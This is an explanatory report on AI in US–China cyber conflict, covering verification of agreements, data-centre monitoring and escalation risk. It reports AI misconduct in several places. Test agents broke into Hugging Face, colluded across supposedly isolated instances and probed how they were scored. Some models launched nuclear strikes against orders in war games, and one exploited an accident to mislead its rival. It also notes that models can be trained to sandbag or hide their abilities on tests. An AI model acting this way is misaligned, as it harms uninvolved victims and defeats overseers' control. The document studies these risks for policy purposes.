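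These numbers may make the situation look worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, and the company can miss unannounced repairs. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also removed many duplicates from the November totals, which makes the comparison with May inexact. On the other hand, a flaw counts as repaired once the project has a fix, even if the hospitals and banks that use the software have not installed it.

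In May Anthropic could reasonably say it was too early to judge, because projects normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation no longer covers reports sent before August. Its other reason was that open-source maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded. A severe flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Companies can move faster on code they own. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

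Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of the low number of repairs in June and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. Its dashboard now includes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check the published details against what the company recorded, but they can't yet judge the hidden findings.

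So the head start is most useful to companies that have their own engineers and control their own code. For software maintained by volunteers, another few months of restricted access would achieve little without more people to make repairs. Some of the benefit reaches China, because a Chinese hospital that uses Firefox or Linux can install the same fixes as an American one. But Anthropic also says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet reported, because it lacks the capacity. Chinese officials would want to know whether the NSA can see the unreported flaws, and Anthropic has no obvious way to prove that the agency can't.

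## Can compliance be verified?

Like Anthropic with its unreported flaws, a government that made a promise about cyber operations would have to prove that something was not happening. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, and its difficulty depends on what the agreement limits. The two governments could restrict who owns a capable model, how developers train it, whether agencies deploy it in agents, or which targets anyone may attack.

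### What an inspector could observe

Owning a model leaves the least evidence for inspectors to find. A model is a set of files that fits on ordinary storage drives, so an inspector can test the model a laboratory declares but can't rule out copies elsewhere. Copies of open-weight models are certain to exist elsewhere. The test may also mislead, since a developer could train a model to do badly on it.

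Training a frontier model from scratch is easier to detect, because it takes months of work and thousands of specialised chips, and the data centres and power supplies are hard to hide. Adapting an existing model for hacking takes far fewer chips and much less time. OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly by training it to refuse fewer requests. An inspector who read the training data for such a model would find exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, but a company building a purely defensive product would use similar ones.

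Running an agent takes so little computing that it could go unnoticed among a data centre's other work. At the prices recorded on AISI's hardest cyber range, an agency could attempt hundreds of intrusions for less than one specialist's salary. The company running the model can read the agent's logs, but a rival government can't. Even with the logs, that government might not be able to tell an attack from an authorised test, because a security firm testing a hospital with permission issues much the same commands as an intruder. The difference is the firm's contract with the hospital.

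A ban on disrupting certain targets, such as waterworks, is easier to check than a limit on AI models, because the victim holds much of the evidence. Engineers who find erased control software after a blackout know that something has happened without visiting a foreign laboratory. A ban on pre-positioning, which means gaining access to networks in preparation for a later attack, is much harder to check because a careful intruder can go unnoticed, as Volt Typhoon did for years inside American networks.

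### How inspectors told two missiles apart

Arms control treaties have dealt with look-alike weapons before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, which the Soviets were still assembling at a plant in Votkinsk. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters, so the Americans worried that SS-20s might leave the plant disguised as SS-25s.

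The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the solution, which allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the plant and watch its gates day and night, but not to go inside. They weighed, measured and scanned railcars large enough to carry an SS-20. The scanner could distinguish the SS-20's second stage, which was 2.87 metres long, from the SS-25's, which was 3.07 metres. Eight times a year the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look at the missile.

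At missile bases, inspectors measured neutrons. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the radiation outside their canisters differed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a team took benchmark readings from both types in summer 1989, and Soviet escorts confirmed them. A canister passed later inspections if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open it. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings.

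All these checks compared a physical object with a standard both sides had accepted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to understand how models work by studying their internal calculations, but these methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Software also "leaves nothing to weigh or count," according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

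An inspector could count the copies of a model on a particular computer. But the count would be of little use, because someone could make another copy in minutes, whereas the Soviet Union had to build each additional SS-20 missile in a factory. The count also wouldn't show how anyone used the model, and that is the sound part of Dodge and Hochberg's category-error argument.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed inspections for AI in machines such as military drones. Inspectors would choose the parts that AI must not control, such as the system that fires a weapon, and examine only the software and chips connected to them. A cryptographic fingerprint of the approved code would reveal later changes. These inspections might work for a drone because its firing system is separate from its navigation. They are poorly suited to a hacking agent, which uses the same ability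 to write and run commands for both permitted and forbidden work.

### Monitoring that gives away secrets

Inspections that detect cheating also expose the inspected country's weaknesses. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this trade-off between transparency and security, with one state that might arm secretly and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to be likely enough to detect secret arming that cheating isn't too tempting. But if monitoring is too intrusive, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough to deter cheating without being too intrusive.

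Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that protected him, because either could have hidden a weapons programme. The same access would have shown how to overthrow him, and the United States was trying to arrange his overthrow. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

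States can avoid the trade-off when they can see enough without inspectors. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. The INF negotiators reduced the problem by choosing a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Even so, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side would not let the railcar scanner at Votkinsk operate until both governments had agreed on changes to address Soviet concerns.

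Coe and Vaynman say that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels. Inspection can also make a cyber capability useless, which gives even a government that fully intends to comply a good reason to refuse. An SS-25 missile still worked after an American had measured it, but a zero-day loses its value once the other side knows about it. If China showed inspectors a flaw it could use against controllers in American power stations, the manufacturer could start writing a fix the same day. Proof that Chinese hackers had left a waterworks would probably involve explaining how they got in, and the utility could use that explanation to search for other intruders.

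Cryptography can protect some of this information. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for states to compare their stocks of secret software flaws without showing them to each other. Each state lists its flaws in a standard form, by affected product, type of weakness and vulnerable function. The system then compares the lists in encrypted form and reports only the matches. A state that learns its rival knows of the same flaw has less reason to keep it secret, since disclosure would protect its own hospitals and banks and end the rival's advantage. Matches may become more common if American and Chinese AI models search the same software for flaws.

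But ExTRUST can find only flaws that at least two states have entered, so it would miss flaws that only one state holds, which are the most useful for an attack. A state could also leave its best exploits off the list. Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that two different flaws can receive the same description, or one flaw two descriptions.

Inspectors can check a declaration of nuclear warheads by visiting a bunker and comparing its contents with the declaration. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes encrypted records for tracking warheads, but treats them as an addition to on-site inspections. Inspectors have no corresponding place to check whether a list of exploits is complete.

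### How a better monitor can make agreement harder

Better technology would not necessarily bring the two governments closer to a deal. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that improving one part of verification can make another worse. His example is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it.

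Suppose American laboratories give China summaries of how they use their chips. Better analysis software helps China spot an undeclared run, but it also lets China infer how often the laboratories run experiments and where they are short of computing power. Washington responds by limiting the data. China then becomes less sure that the United States is complying, and Chinese critics of the agreement use this to demand greater access. Granting it would increase American fears of spying, and the dispute over data would start again.

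The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 had a similar problem. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some inspections were necessary. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept rather than technical calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

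How much AI resembles past cases depends on which part a government wants to monitor. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley draws on its comparison of missile silos, which are easy to identify, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places large data centres between the two, because they are visible but can serve a shop and an intelligence agency on the same day. An agent running on a rented server is closer to the fermenter and doesn't need its own building.

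Daley proposes building systems that separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected country check what the monitor collected and kept. He calls this property "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state. Logs of cyber operations would be hard to filter this way. A log detailed enough to prove that an officer approved every exploit would also identify the targets and tools. Without those details, a foreign inspector could not compare the log with what had happened on any real network.

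But the cycle isn't inevitable. In the early 1980s American negotiators wanted INF inspections at any time and place, until they realised what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. An agreement became possible because they later accepted that the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations, and asked for access to only one missile production plant.

### What checks on data centres could show

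Most technical work on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centres. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, inspectors have to check both that declared work is what the operator claims and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent ways of gathering evidence.

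| Method | What it could show about a large data centre | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which programs ran, from records the chips keep for confidential analysis | Activity on older or compromised chips |
| Devices that tap traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Work on machines without a tap |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for the computing used | A small job within the margin of error |
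| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations or secret sites known to staff | A project with few, loyal employees |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Employees who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and suspicious purchases | Anything spies fail to find, or can't reveal |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation, but the technical methods could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress, according to Baker and colleagues. The paper covers only the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Its methods could therefore help check that a developer had tested a frontier model before releasing it widely, which would be useful for something like the defensive catch-up period proposed in China Books Review. A hacking campaign with an existing model would normally fall far below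 this scale.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One design combines monitoring hardware with a shared data centre that both sides have inspected and that can analyse sensitive records without exposing them. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the task hard by assuming that developers can train models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

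They are much less hopeful about weapons that use AI, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years. How well a cyber agent could be monitored depends on where it runs. The proposed hardware might record its activity in a monitored data centre, but not if the agent moved to a laptop or ran on the victim's own computers, as the tools of one group linked to China reportedly did.

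*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas a government could divide a large training run among many small sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods in the paper need years of research.

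One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to restrict how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group could still answer text requests but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would do little about cyber operations, because a model can direct an agent just by answering text requests. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring every running copy of a model essential for many agreements but difficult, since inspectors would need to know where all the copies are. Keeping a model's parameters locked inside a monitored data centre would help, but the parameters of open-weight models are already public.

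A more ambitious proposal would verify compliance with hardware installed alongside the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor, which monitors the data entering and leaving the chip. The second processor could certify that training a model had used less than an agreed amount of computing without revealing the exact figure, confirm the chip's approximate location, or block a model that lacks agreed safeguards. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys that make the certificates trustworthy.

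Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this hardware is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. They acknowledge that it could govern only the most advanced AI. They also think it would be very difficult to design tests that still work when a developer has trained a model to hide its abilities. Even a perfectly sealed chip could not detect whether the owner of a distant network had agreed to a security test, so a permitted model could still be used for forbidden work unless someone checked each target's consent.

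All these systems also face a time limit, which gets shorter the longer an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two rivals, one of which starts six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes research advances faster the later it starts. In the paper's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed research at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. The leader would therefore have less time to detect and respond to a later breach.

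Faster detection requires more monitoring, which costs money. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe and assumes that every reported violation is real, which probably makes verification look easier than it would be. The paper doesn't model cyber operations. An agency could use an existing model to break into a power company while fully complying with the pause.

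### Attribution as evidence after the fact

A rule about targets can work without inspectors in foreign data centres, because the victim can investigate its own network. Attribution then serves as verification after the fact. Investigators use logs and malicious code to reconstruct what happened, then compare the code, servers and working habits with those in earlier cases. This may identify a group, but linking the group to a government often takes other evidence, such as intercepted messages or payment records. Officials still have to decide whether the operation broke the rule.

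Attackers can interfere with each step. Volt Typhoon hid behind hijacked routers. In February 2018, hackers disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware containing false clues that pointed to North Korea. A government that acted on those clues could have punished the wrong country. More than two years later, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

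AI could weaken some of the clues investigators use to identify attackers. If agents keep building new tools, as OpenAI's models did on the Zero Energy range, investigators will have less old code to compare them with. Agents can also work at any hour, so the timing of their activity may not suggest a time zone. AI can create better evidence when an outside company runs the model, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case, but a government that runs its own model leaves no such evidence.

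Publishing evidence brings back the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman describe a "disclosure dilemma": a state that proves a rival has cheated may make it harder to catch the rival next time. If the NSA learned about an intrusion by listening inside a Chinese ministry, the ministry could use a detailed public accusation to work out which of its computers to check. Without the details, other governments would have to trust the American account.

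These limits favour simple rules about effects. To enforce a ban on disabling waterworks, the victim needs evidence of the damage and of which state was responsible. Sisson's proposed rule that only humans may initiate certain attacks would also require evidence of who gave the order and what the agent decided on its own, which only the attacker is likely to have.

### What an alarm would mean

Investigators will sometimes miss a breach and sometimes report one that did not happen. An example with invented numbers shows how much these errors matter. Two governments have promised not to hack each other's hospitals. Before seeing any new evidence, officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the other side is breaking the promise in a given year. Their monitoring detects 70 percent of breaches, but it also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of years without a breach.

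In 1,000 such years there would be 100 with a breach, and monitoring would detect 70 of them. It would also raise 90 false alarms in the 900 years without a breach. Only 70 of the 160 alarms would be genuine. The probability of a breach after an alarm is therefore

0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.07 / 0.16 ≈ 44 percent.

An alarm makes a breach more than four times as likely as officials had thought, yet the accused government is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. Different improvements in the evidence have very different effects:

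| Evidence | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| One alarm, as above | 44% |
| One alarm, with detection raised from 70 to 90 percent | 50% |
| One alarm, with false alarms cut from 10 to 2 percent | 80% |
| Alarms from two independent checks of the original quality | 84% |
| An alarm from one such check and nothing from the other | 21% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than finding more breaches, because years without a breach are much more common than years with one. A second check also helps, but only if it is independent. Two security firms that rely on the same forged piece of code can make the same mistake. A useful second source might be the logs of the company that ran the model, or records from a different victim. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but note that frequent ones make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished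 anyway.

The result also depends on what officials believed beforehand. After the same alarm, an official who had put the chance of a breach at 30 percent would raise it to 75 percent, while one who had put it at 2 percent would raise it to only about 13 percent. Both would be reasoning correctly, so technical experts could agree on how accurate the monitoring was while their governments drew opposite conclusions.

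### Whether partial verification is enough

Optimists reply that an agreement doesn't need certainty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, because a state that benefits from the agreement has something to lose if its rival catches it cheating. Gan calculates that a detection probability of about 32 percent could be enough to deter a breach at the start of the example, although a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about 68 percent of the time. In the hospital example, a year without an alarm lowers the estimated chance of a breach from 10 percent to under 4 percent.

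Large campaigns also give investigators many chances to discover an intrusion. If each intrusion independently carries a 10 percent risk of discovery, a state that breaks into 20 hospitals has an 88 percent chance of being discovered at least once. Lumen's work on Volt Typhoon suggests that a campaign's size can lead to its discovery. But false alarms also become more likely as investigators check more networks. With an independent 10 percent risk per check, checking 20 untouched networks carries the same 88 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so investigators would need a second, more careful check before making an accusation.

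This reply works best for rules whose breach causes visible damage, and for campaigns that have to reach many targets. It is much weaker for pre-positioning. A state planning to cut power to one naval base may need access to only a few systems, and it can leave them alone until it uses them. Missing two breaches out of three might be tolerable if each exposed some patient records, but not if one of them could cut power to the base.

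Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington has often been reluctant to act on violations because it wanted to protect the arms control process, and so kept observing agreements long after its opponents had stopped. The United States has penalised Chinese hackers and their employers, but it had no bilateral agreement on AI that an accusation might endanger. If such an agreement existed, officials faced with a 44 percent alarm would have another reason to wait for better evidence, and a government that wanted to cheat could count on that delay.

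## Can escalation be controlled?

A government that waits for better evidence of a breach also gives itself and its rival time to avoid a fight. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. Rival states have broken into each other's networks for decades without going to war over it, and the main disagreement about AI is whether the reasons they have avoided war will last.

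### Why hacking has rarely led to war

No publicly known cyber operation has started a war between two states. The clearest armed responses to hacking came during conflicts that were already violent. In May 2019, for instance, during a weekend of rockets and air strikes, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. Leaders have also used hacking as a substitute for bombing. American newspapers reported that in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes on Iran but let a cyber attack on Iranian military computers go ahead.

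Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan (2019) offer four reasons for this restraint in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*. A government that wants to answer one cyber attack with another may not have access to a suitable target when it needs it. Even with access, the effect is uncertain and often small. Using the access also exposes it, so officials may prefer to save it. Finally, few cyber attacks do enough harm to make bombing seem a reasonable reply.

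Public opinion may restrain leaders too. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, 2019) reports survey experiments in which Americans read about attacks on their country carried out by different means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyber attack than after other attacks, even when they thought the damage was comparable. The experiments measured how citizens react to a short description, and a president may react differently to a real blackout.

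War games come closer to a leader's situation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on games in which 580 players led a fictional country through a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that hackers could exploit a weakness in their own nuclear command system. These teams didn't rush to use their weapons before losing them, although some theorists had feared they would. But some considered automating their forces or giving commanders advance permission to launch. Teams that could hack the rival's system caused more concern, because confidence in the hack encouraged them to plan attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

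Secrecy also helps control escalation, because a victim that discovers an intrusion can investigate quietly, and a government that hasn't publicly accused anyone doesn't have to retaliate to save face. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, which draws on a report from IAPS, adds that human operators have usually calibrated their operations to avoid a serious clash and could pause or abort them.

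A recent case suggests that this tolerance can extend to spying with AI. In December 2026 American officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX, the open-source intrusion framework, against several government agencies, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The targets included networks used by the CIA and FBI. China denied involvement. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, Trump played down Chinese espionage, telling Fox News that "we spy on China, they spy on us". The breach of the CIA's system reportedly exposed no classified information, which made it easier to dismiss.

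No cyber attack has yet killed hundreds of people or stopped an army from deploying in a crisis, so nobody knows whether governments would show restraint after one. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyber attacks have been weak because people can prepare only so many targets and run only so many campaigns at once. It cites the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who found that hackers who try to increase speed, intensity or control usually lose some of the other two. AI agents might ease that trade-off by attacking again before the victim finishes repairs. If so, some of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons would no longer apply. This is a forecast. Cyber attacks achieved little in most of the wars the paper reviews, and several of its contributors work for companies with an interest in AI security tools.

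### What AI could change

IAPS is most concerned about "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which could run a whole campaign without continuing human direction. Just Security sets the threshold at agents that can carry out operations now requiring roughly tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. It considers such agents technically feasible before 2030 if current trends continue. Less capable agents could already create some of the same risks.

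An agent can act before the people responsible for it have consulted anyone. Suppose a Chinese agent disables an American supply server, and an American defensive agent replies by disabling the computer that sent the commands, which turns out to belong to a hospital in Malaysia. This could all happen in two minutes, before a diplomat in any of the three countries has heard about it. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, calls the danger a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. In that crash, trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes. An automatic five-second pause on one exchange helped to stop the fall, but nobody has the authority to pause both sides of a cyber conflict.

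The evidence for a flash war is theoretical, with limited support from the games in which vulnerable teams considered automation. Armed forces are working on agents that could make one possible. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on US Army Cyber Command documents about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would find their own way through computer systems and "neutralize" targets. The documents describe what the Army wants from contractors. Its cyber commander had said a week earlier that people were still involved in all his agents' work.

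AI also lets attackers carry out many intrusions at once. In an alert on 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that intruders using ARTEX had in some cases gained high-level access to a network in less than three hours. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and Microsoft had separately reported that a China-aligned group used the tool against hundreds of organisations, according to Gulf News. The FBI's alert did not attribute the breaches of American agencies to China. These events show that AI can increase the number of intrusions, but none of them led to a military response. But a government that finds 200 intrusions in one morning could mistake separate criminal and spying operations for a single coordinated attack.

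Governments have misread intrusions in this way before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into computers at American military bases. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had advised them. Washington waited for the investigation, so the case is evidence of restraint as well as of the risk. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that states face the same risk with each other, because spying and preparation for an attack look alike to the victim.

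AI may make such mistakes more likely. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, a literature review, concludes that AI makes it harder to distinguish between spying, preparation and minor attacks, and that officials who rely too much on automated attribution could blame the wrong country in a fast-moving crisis. The review is based on the abstracts of 15 articles, so it is better evidence of what scholars fear than of what has happened.

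Mistakes about nuclear systems would be the most dangerous. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment explained in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If a state attacked one to weaken a conventional offensive, its rival might conclude that a nuclear first strike was coming. A missile from Russia reaches the United States in about 25 minutes, which leaves hardly any time to work out what an intruder intended.

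Nobody has publicly documented a cyber attack that caused such a scare, so the case rests on theory and war games. But ordinary faults show how little warning operators might have. In October 2010, an American base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes because a piece of equipment failed. The same failure during a crisis over Taiwan could have looked like sabotage. Senior American commanders have considered the cyber threat to their nuclear command systems small, partly because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected, but modernisation will connect more of it.

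Even if AI agents were no more careless than people, they could cause more crises simply by carrying out more operations. In a hypothetical case where one intrusion in a thousand touches a machine connected to the rival's nuclear forces, a state that carried out 50 independent intrusions a year would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one such contact. With 2,000 intrusions, the chance would be about 86 percent.

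### When an agent exceeds its orders

The remaining danger, that an agent does something its operators didn't want, has the most direct evidence. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so to complete the task in their test, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the case and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

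The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. This delay is worrying for crisis management, because for a week OpenAI might have honestly but wrongly denied responsibility, even to a government asking on the victim's behalf.

The breach of Australia's Medicare health data portal and the incidents that made AISI pause its riskiest tests also involved targets the agents' operators had not chosen. No army ran the agents, and none of the incidents brought two governments into conflict.

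David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, says such behaviour makes it "incredibly dangerous" to build autonomous systems with orders to neutralise threats, Biddle reports. Krueger isn't a neutral observer, because he founded an organisation that campaigns for a halt to AI development, but the incidents support his narrower claim that agents sometimes attack systems nobody told them to. They don't show how often this would happen in a military operation. A military agent might have stricter limits than one in a laboratory test, though its operators would also train it to get past other people's security.

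People lost control of cyber weapons long before AI agents existed. The NotPetya malware first reached companies on 27 June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread automatically. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and sanctions and criminal charges followed, but no government answered with force.

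NotPetya therefore supports both sides of the argument. It shows that an attack on one country can paralyse companies in dozens of others, and that governments can absorb billions of dollars in damage without going to war. But the eight months between the attack and the accusations left time for anger to cool, and the attack didn't hit an army in the middle of a crisis. NotPetya also followed fixed instructions, so once specialists had a copy, they could work out what it would do next and advise companies how to protect themselves. An AI agent can change its plan when a defender blocks it, so defenders would learn less about its next step from a copy of its software.

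### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also tested how AI models behave when they make the decisions in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models act for eight imaginary countries, which could trade, negotiate, hack, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Violent actions were less common than peaceful ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear attack. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now obsolete, but Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 later models. Some of these launched nuclear strikes after a supervisor had ordered them not to, and better reasoning didn't remove the problem.

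The most detailed newer work is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had three models play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

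Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two appearances. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

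None of the models chose any of the eight options for making a concession. After nuclear threats and strikes, opponents reduced their level of force only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change.

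Payne also built accidents into the game: the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with something more violent, and only the model that had suffered the accident knew. This happened at least once in 86 percent of games. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out war. According to the paper's main text, both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents, but according to some of its footnotes, the model chose them. Models also tried to take advantage of accidents. Gemini reasoned that one had "likely convinced Beta that I am more risk-prone than I actually am", and decided to use this impression to secure its gains. A government could be tempted to do the same, which is one reason a rival might not trust it to report an accident honestly.

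Such games are good evidence of how particular models behave under particular instructions, which matters if an army uses those models to recommend a response or run an operation. An agency could run thousands of games with its own model and look for conditions that make it more aggressive. The agency would need to vary the deadlines, because a model that seems cautious without a deadline may behave very differently when time is short.

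The games are poor evidence of what governments would do. Governments are made up of people who disagree, fear for their families and remember Hiroshima, and their generals can object to orders. Language models learn from text, including Cold War writing that treats nuclear strikes abstractly. Payne's instructions also caused some of the aggression by describing one leader as unpredictable and warning a rising power that its opportunity might not return. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and argues that researchers must check where models reason as people do before relying on such games. He cites an earlier comparison in which language models played a US–China crisis more aggressively than national security experts did.

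### An AI agent playing Beijing

On 21 July 2026, members of Congress took part in an exercise about a fictional crisis over Taiwan. They defended American transport networks against Red Kraken, an AI agent that played a real government. The think tank CSIS made the agent and trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten areas. Five were traditional targets such as ports and freight railways, and five involved AI or data, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won an area if it placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. The Americans then protected the main transport hubs but neglected commercial services, so the agent attacked the ports again, along with the software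 and IT companies that connect shippers with terminals. In the last move, it tampered with the data that AI systems use to schedule cargo and assign scarce transport.

CSIS concludes that Beijing could use such attacks to delay American forces while leaving Washington unsure whether it was facing a warning, preparations for war or the start of an attack. A cyber campaign could plausibly cause a dangerous mistake this way. But the published account doesn't cover how the American team would have retaliated or whether China would have backed down. CSIS lists escalation risk among the subjects for later, more detailed exercises.

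The think tank also says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, although the evidence for that is weak. The agent's choices resembled past Chinese operations, but it had learned from them, and a single game offers no comparison with what Chinese commanders would have decided. Red Kraken is more useful for finding neglected weaknesses, because each defensive choice prompted the agent to look for an easier target.

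### Limits that operators can build in

Governments can make their own agents less likely to cause a crisis. Suppose an American unit sends an agent to copy delivery schedules from a company that supplies the Chinese navy. Four safeguards would help, but engineers at the company would see very little of them:

| Safeguard | What it does | How it could fail | What the company's engineers would see |
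|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on targets | A separate program blocks commands to any machine not on an approved list | An approved server also controls the cranes in a port | Only the machines the agent has entered so far |
| Expiry | The agent's software deletes itself after ten days | A copy survives without the expiry date | Nothing, unless they find the software and decode it in time |
| Stop command | An officer orders every copy to halt | The order can't reach a machine that is cut off from the internet | Sudden silence, which could also mean that the intruder is hiding |
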